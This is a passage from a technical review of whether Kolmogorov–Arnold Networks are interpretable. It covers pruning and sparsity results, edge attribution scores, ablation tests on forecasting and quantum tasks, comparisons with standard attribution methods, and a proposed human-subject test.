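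Sparsity can also remove behaviour that matters. One of their tasks was to simulate an ecosystem of three species whose populations vary chaotically, so that small differences grow over time. The leading Lyapunov exponent, the standard measure of this growth, is 0.0081 for the true system and was 0.0067 for the typical ordinary KAN. With the same penalty as for concrete, the typical symbolified network kept 22.5 of 27 edge functions, but its exponent was about zero, so it was no longer chaotic. A penalty a tenth as strong brought the typical exponent back to 0.0066, though results still varied between seeds.

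### How many edges survive

The next table compares the sizes before and after simplification for these tasks. The gated network for concrete started with extra connections, so its "before" figure is the size of the ordinary KAN. Figures for the symbolified networks are medians, so they may not be whole numbers.

| Task and method | Edges before | Edges after | Share left | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
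| exp(sin(πx) + y²), pruning | 15 | 3 | 20% | exact formula found |
| Knots, three inputs kept | 31 | 17 | 55% | 81.6% to 78.2% correct |
| Electrons, pruning | 16 | 11 | 69% | 98.4% to 97.7% correct |
| Concrete, gates and depth choice | 351 (ordinary KAN) | 64 | 18% | error 4.91 to 4.87 MPa |
| Concrete, symbolified | 448 | 61 | 14% | error 4.90 to 5.27 MPa |
| Superconductors, symbolified | 30 | 16 | 53% | error 18.8 to 19.5 K |
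| Wing noise, symbolified | 30 | 26 | 87% | error 2.05 to 2.02 dB |
| Ecosystem, symbolified | 27 | 22.5 | 83% | error about five times as large |

The share of edge functions left after pruning does not rise steadily with the difficulty of the task, because it also depends on how oversized the network was at the start. The networks for concrete lost the largest shares, but they began with many more edge functions than the others. The number left is more useful to a reader, and it is at most 64, which a person can look through in an afternoon.

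These tasks have at most 17 inputs, and the ordinary KANs in the table have at most 448 edges. The language model that Alves and Vicente audited had 884,736 edges. If training with a penalty left 14% of them, as it did on the concrete data, about 120,000 would remain. The share could be much lower, since nobody seems to have trained a KAN language model of that size to be sparse. But the results on small tasks give no reason to expect a reduction from hundreds of thousands of edges to a few dozen.

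### Curves or sparsity?

If a pruned KAN is readable, the reason could be its curves or simply its small number of connections. One way to find out is to make an ordinary network sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The neurons used an ordinary fixed activation function.

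The team then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They replaced all other parts with their average values. At the same level of task performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only a circuit from the network severely damaged performance on its task.

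The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a reader could plausibly find it without knowing the task in advance.

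Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from the graph, which has no learned curves, that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly, and it did.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team struggled to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. Some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. The team also forced three quarters of the neuron values and similar signals to be zero, so sparse weights may not fully explain the results.

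Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights in such models. They deleted one weight at a time and asked a language model to write a rule for where the predictions changed, for example near verbs of speaking such as "shouted". They accepted a rule if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

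By their strictest standard, 9.6% of the non-zero weights in a sparse model trained on simple stories had such a rule, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, the figure was 15%. Sparsity clearly helped, even without learned curves, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had no short description that passed the test.

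The results on concrete also suggest that sparsity, not the choice of simpler curves, shrinks the graph. One method kept ordinary splines and ended with 64 edges, while the other replaced them with simpler standard functions and ended with 61. The standard functions did make individual edges easier to name.

The best argument for curves is that one curve can replace many neurons. A KAN needs only one edge function to compute y² between −1 and 1 with an error of at most 0.001. A ReLU network that joins points on the parabola with straight lines needs 32 lines for the same accuracy, and so about 32 neurons with 64 connections. If both networks are as sparse as they can be, the KAN has far fewer parts to read.

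A reader of the ReLU network could add up the outputs of those 32 neurons and plot the total as a single curve, but only if y is the sole input to each neuron. Otherwise, the total depends on other inputs too. Sparse connections can therefore yield a readable curve even in an MLP. A KAN provides the curve from the start, but its horizontal axis is still hard to interpret if the KAN's nodes have hundreds of incoming edges.

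Sparsity therefore seems to account for most of the improvement in readability, and flexible curves reduce the number of parts further where the data contain strongly curved relationships of one variable. The curves may help less in language models. The edge functions in Alves and Vicente's best model were gentle curves on a coarse grid, which a few ReLU neurons could approximate, so replacing neurons with such curves would remove far fewer parts than in the parabola example. No published study seems to have trained a sparse KAN and an equally accurate sparse MLP on the same task and compared how well people understand them.

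## Testing explanations built from edge functions

A reader who has pruned a KAN and plotted the remaining edge functions can give a plausible explanation of the network, but it may be wrong even if every plot is exact. Suppose a KAN receives readings u and v from two thermometers in the same room. One edge adds 5u to a hidden node and another adds −5v. When both thermometers read 20 degrees, the edges contribute 100 and −100, so the node's value is 0. Both plots show steep lines, but the edges cancel whenever the thermometers agree.

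Conversely, an edge that looks weak can have a large effect on the output. If its curve is 0.01w and the next curve multiplies the node's value by 1,000, raising w by 1 raises the output by 10, although the first plot looks flat.

Changing the network can reveal both mistakes, but the result depends on which change is made. Removing one thermometer edge shifts the node's value by 100 at 20 degrees, while removing both has no effect. Someone who removed edges one at a time would wrongly conclude that each was vital.

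### Passing importance back from the output

The activity ranking in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* and the original pruning method both judge an edge by the height of its own curve. *KAN 2.0* replaces this measure with an attribution score that starts at the output and works backwards. Let E_ij be the standard deviation, over the data, of what the edge from node i to node j supplies, and let N_j be the standard deviation of node j's value. Every output node has a score of 1, and the other scores follow from

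$$B_{ij}=A_j\,\frac{E_{ij}}{N_j},\qquad A_i=\sum_j B_{ij}$$

where B is the score of an edge and A is the score of a node. An edge's score is therefore its share of the variation at the next node, multiplied by that node's own importance. (The shares can add up to more than 1, because standard deviations do not add.)

In the running example, exp(sin(πx) + y²), the exponential is the only edge into the output, so it and the hidden node both score 1. If x and y are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the standard deviations are 0.71 for the sine, 0.30 for the parabola and 0.77 for the hidden node. The sine scores 0.92 and the parabola 0.39.

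This corrects three faults of the simple measure. An edge scores zero if it leads to a node that does not affect the network's output, however tall the edge's curve is. Shifting two curves vertically by amounts that cancel does not change the scores, because adding a constant does not affect a standard deviation. Rescaling a node does not change the scores either, because E and N change by the same factor.

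*KAN 2.0* gives two examples. In a network trained on the running example, many first-layer edges were active but led only to inactive ones, and the attribution score removed them from the diagram. The second example is a network trained on (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², where all four inputs matter equally. Their attribution scores were equal, but the simple measure ranked x₃ and x₄ above x₁ and x₂.

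The score does not solve the thermometer problem. Suppose the output is (5u − 5v) + w, where u and v are the two thermometer readings. Each of the three variables has a standard deviation of 1, and u and v differ only by independent errors of about 0.01 each. Then w accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the output, but its edges score about 1 and the two thermometer edges score about 5 each. Removing just one thermometer edge would greatly distort the output, as its high score suggests, but a reader can't tell from the scores that the pair could be ignored.

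Another tool in *KAN 2.0* sets an edge to zero and then retrains the network. One KAN had learned the formula for relativistic mass using both β, the velocity as a fraction of the speed of light, and γ, which equals 1/√(1 − β²). The retrained network had a typical error of 0.000002 without β, compared with 0.00065 without γ. This fits the physics, because relativistic mass is the rest mass times γ. Because the network is retrained, the test identifies an adequate simpler network but does not show how the original one worked.

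### Removing edges from a forecasting model

Mysore (2026), in *Temporal Functional Circuits*, argues that "visualizing learned splines is not the same as explaining forecasts" and tests edges by removing them without retraining. His model predicts future values of a series, such as weather measurements, from past ones. It adds a KAN's correction to an ordinary linear forecast:

$$\hat y=f_{\text{lin}}(x)+g(x)\,f_{\text{KAN}}(x)$$

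The gate g lies between 0 and 1, and a penalty in training keeps it nearly closed unless the correction helps. The full model has two such corrections, one for the slow trend in the series and one for the residual left after subtracting the trend.

Mysore links each edge to a period of time by tracing it back to a part of the model's input. The model cuts 336 past time steps into 41 overlapping patches of 16 steps and turns each patch into 32 numbers. These 1,312 numbers enter a KAN layer with 64 nodes, which has 83,968 edges. An edge that starts at input 1,299 belongs to patch 40, counting from zero, because 1,299/32 is between 40 and 41. This patch covers the most recent 16 steps. The edge's horizontal axis is still a mixture of all 16 values, so Mysore uses gradients to measure how the edge's contribution responds to small changes in each value.

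He then ranked the first-layer edges by the distance between the highest and lowest points of their curves. On the weather data, silencing the top 50 residual edges raised the squared error by 0.00022, or 0.15%. Silencing 50 random edges or the 50 lowest-ranked ones had no measurable effect. When Mysore replaced all the KAN's weights with random ones, the effect of silencing the top edges vanished, so the ranking reflects something the network learned.

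A second test removes only the spline from an edge and keeps the fixed curve b that every edge contains. For the top 20 weather edges, this did 41% as much damage as silencing them completely, so the learned shape matters to the forecast. On a dataset of electrical transformer readings where the gate was almost closed, removing the spline did only 6% as much damage as silencing.

Some of the most eye-catching curves did little or nothing to reduce the error. The three weather edges with the widest range have an S-shaped curve, an oscillating curve and a curve with a kink. Silencing the S-shaped edge barely changed the error, and silencing the oscillating one reduced it very slightly. Silencing the edge with the kink raised the error by 0.000014, about as much as silencing the top five edges together.

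Mysore also measured how much of the KAN's total contribution comes from the top edges. Removing both corrections entirely raised the error by 6.9% on the weather data and by 49.7% on data from solar power plants. The table shows the increase in error from removing the top edges as a share of the increase from removing both corrections.

| Top edges removed | Weather | Solar power |
|---|---|---|
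| 50 | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 13.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | 35.0% | 7.8% |

Even 5,000 plots would leave most of the correction unexplained, especially on the solar data, where the KAN matters most. The total includes the trend correction, so the residual edges alone might never reach 100%. Computation in this forecasting model is also distributed across many edges. The tests measure only how much worse the forecasts get, not whether a reader could have predicted which forecasts would rise or fall.

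One result seems to contradict *KAN 2.0*. To account for the later layers, Mysore ranked edges by their output multiplied by the forecast's sensitivity to it. On the weather data, removing the edges ranked highest by this score did only about a twentieth as much damage as removing those with the widest range. This may be partly because he summed the sensitivity over all future steps, so an edge that raises early forecasts and lowers later ones can appear unimportant. He also scored only 200 preselected edges, which apparently did not include the three with the widest range. A score that is better in principle therefore still needs testing on the network being studied.

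### A quantum task with known formulas

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsified Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Interpretable Quantum State Tomography*, chose a task with a known answer. They simulated three qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, in states that combine 000 and 111. Three numbers describe such a state: z compares the probabilities of 000 and 111, and c and s describe how the two parts are linked. The KAN had to predict these numbers from the noisy averages of 63 kinds of measurement, which physicists label with strings such as ZZZ and XYY. Textbook formulas need only 12 of the 63, four for each number. For example,

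$$z=\tfrac14(ZII+IZI+IIZ+ZZZ)$$

The network had shape [63,6,3], with 396 edge functions before pruning. Wu and colleagues first set each input to zero, one at a time. With all ten seeds, the 12 inputs whose removal harmed performance most were exactly the 12 in the formulas. They then traced pathways from an input through a hidden node to an output and scored each pathway by multiplying the strengths of its two edges. In the network they examined most closely, the four strongest pathways to each output all started at inputs in that output's formula.

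The weaker pathways fit the formulas less well. For s, the four strongest pathways score between 0.158 and 0.172 and the next only 0.024, so the formula describes the main pathways well. For c, the four strongest score between 0.110 and 0.148, but three others score about 0.066 and start at ZZZ, ZII and IZI, which are not in its formula. Without noise, these three measurements equal one another in every state of this family, so their contributions could cancel like those of the thermometers. The scores do not include signs, so they cannot show whether this happens.

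As a control, Wu and colleagues shuffled the correct answers during training, so there was nothing real to learn. On average, fewer than one of the 12 inputs in the formula then ranked among the 12 most important. A linear readout of the hidden nodes, which had recovered z, c and s almost perfectly, failed completely. This makes it unlikely that the method would find the physics in a network that had not learned it. However, they did not repeat the pathway analysis on the shuffled networks or remove pathways to test their effect. They describe their evidence as convergent and do not claim to have proved how the network computes its answers.

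Without the formulas, nobody could have made this check or said that a route from ZZZ to c was out of place. The task was also easy, because each answer is a simple weighted sum. LASSO, a standard form of linear regression that favours few inputs, found the same 12 measurements and had nearly the same typical error (0.0132, against 0.0126 for the KAN). Most of the important edge functions were close to straight lines. The study therefore shows that pathways in a small KAN can match known physics on a problem where a simpler method already gives the formula.

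Wu and colleagues also trained an MLP of the same shape. Its most important inputs matched the formulas less closely, but it also predicted less accurately, and they do not treat the comparison as fair.

### A reading that failed its test

An explanation is more convincing if it makes a prediction that could turn out wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A train–prune–readout–rewrite workflow for interpretable quantum learning*, tested two explanations of a hidden layer this way. They trained complex-valued KANs to predict two measures of entanglement between two qubits, and pruned the shared layer to nine nodes. Rotating each qubit separately changes neither measure, so the nine nodes might hold quantities that also stay fixed under these rotations.

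Zhang and colleagues rotated states that were not in the training data, and the node values changed a great deal, which ruled out the first reading. The second reading was that the nodes carry nine correlations between measurements on the two qubits, and these correlations change under rotation in a known way. Before the rotation, they had fitted a linear formula that computes the correlations from the node values. After the rotation, the same formula still explained 97–98% of the variation in the correlations.

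This shows what information the nodes contain, but not that later edges use it in that form. The test also needs only node values, so researchers could run it on an MLP. The pruned networks explained only about 86% of the variation in the two measures.

Another experiment in the same study shows why matching outputs is a weak test. Zhang and colleagues trained a KAN to compute the entropy of a single qubit, which involves a logarithm, and then searched for a short formula without allowing logarithms. They found a quadratic formula that explained 98% of the variation in the network's outputs. A reader who checked only that figure might mistake the approximation for the exact formula.

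### Comparisons with standard attribution methods

Standard attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to an output, and they work on almost any network. Mysore compared his edge-based method with one of them, integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value. He tested both on an artificial series in which each value depends on the values 3 and 12 steps earlier. The edge-based method scored 0.44 and integrated gradients scored 0.53, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.07.

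The comparison is not quite even, because integrated gradients covered the whole model, while Mysore's edge-based method covered only the KAN corrections. The linear part of the model could learn this series without those corrections. Unlike integrated gradients, Mysore's method can also link a time step to particular edges. Still, a person who only wants to know which past values matter would do better with integrated gradients here.

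In *KANEx*, Shailya, Ravi and colleagues (2026) report a favorable result for KANs on chest X-rays. They replaced the last part of several image classifiers with a KAN and made heatmaps by running the KAN on each region of the image separately. To score a heatmap, they measured how the classifier's confidence changed as they removed or added the highlighted regions. With an ordinary KAN on one type of image network, their heatmaps scored 9.1, compared with 3.9 for Grad-CAM, a standard gradient-based method.

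This does not show that the learned curves made the difference, because an MLP could be run on each region in the same way, and Shailya and colleagues did not test one. Their maps also matched the marked areas of disease poorly. On the other type of image network, the overlap was 0.077 to 0.079, where 1 is a perfect match.

Murthy et al. (2026), in *Interpreting Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Neuroimaging*, score the edges of KANs trained to detect Alzheimer's disease and trace the scores along every path to the input. They report competitive or better results on similar tests. Such results depend on the measure, however, because accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026).

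### Whether people can use the plots

Liu and colleagues wrote that KANs "can easily interact with human users". No published study seems to have tested whether independent users can predict a KAN's outputs from its plots, find a planted fault, or choose an edit that changes its behaviour in a specified way. Shailya and colleagues plan an evaluation with clinicians but have not reported one. *KANLab* (2026) describes a tool for training and probing small KANs in a web browser, which could make such studies easier.

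Research on other models suggests that the results would be hard to predict. *What do we even know about interpretability?* describes an experiment in which people used a model presented as either a set of rules or a logically equivalent points score. They relied more on the points score but made more serious errors with it. Both forms were readable, so readability alone did not determine how well people used the model.

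### A decisive test

A fair test would start with a KAN and an MLP that are equally accurate on the same unseen data. Two groups of equally experienced analysts would each study one of the networks, with the same hours and computing budget. Each group could use whatever tools suited its network, including standard attribution methods and searches for circuits.

Each group of analysts would write an explanation of limited length. Other people, with no access to the network, would use it to predict outputs for new inputs and the effects of changes to the network. They would commit to their predictions before anyone made the changes. The predictions shouldn't come from running the altered network, because a computer can do that exactly for either architecture without anyone understanding the network.

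An independent team would choose the changes only after both groups had handed in their explanations. It would include changes to several parts at once, since removing one thermometer edge has a very different effect from removing both. Halving an edge function is not equivalent to halving a weight, so the team would also have to match the changes by how much they affect the outputs. One possible score, fixed in advance, is

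$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{error of the prediction}}{\text{error of predicting no change}}$$

If an output rises by 0.5 and the reader predicted a rise of 0.4, the reader's error is 0.1. Predicting no change would give an error of 0.5, so the reader's skill is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. A reader who learned nothing useful would score about 0 or less.

In the second half of the test, the team could plant a fault by training both networks on medical records in which a hospital's code number reveals the diagnosis. The analysts would have to discover that the network relies on the code and remove that reliance without retraining. Their score would be the repaired network's accuracy on records where the code is unrelated to the diagnosis.

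Repeating these tests with several seeds, and with networks ranging from a few dozen edges to hundreds of thousands, would show whether any advantage of KANs persists as the networks grow. A third group should study an equally accurate MLP with very few connections, to separate the effect of learned curves from the effect of pruning.
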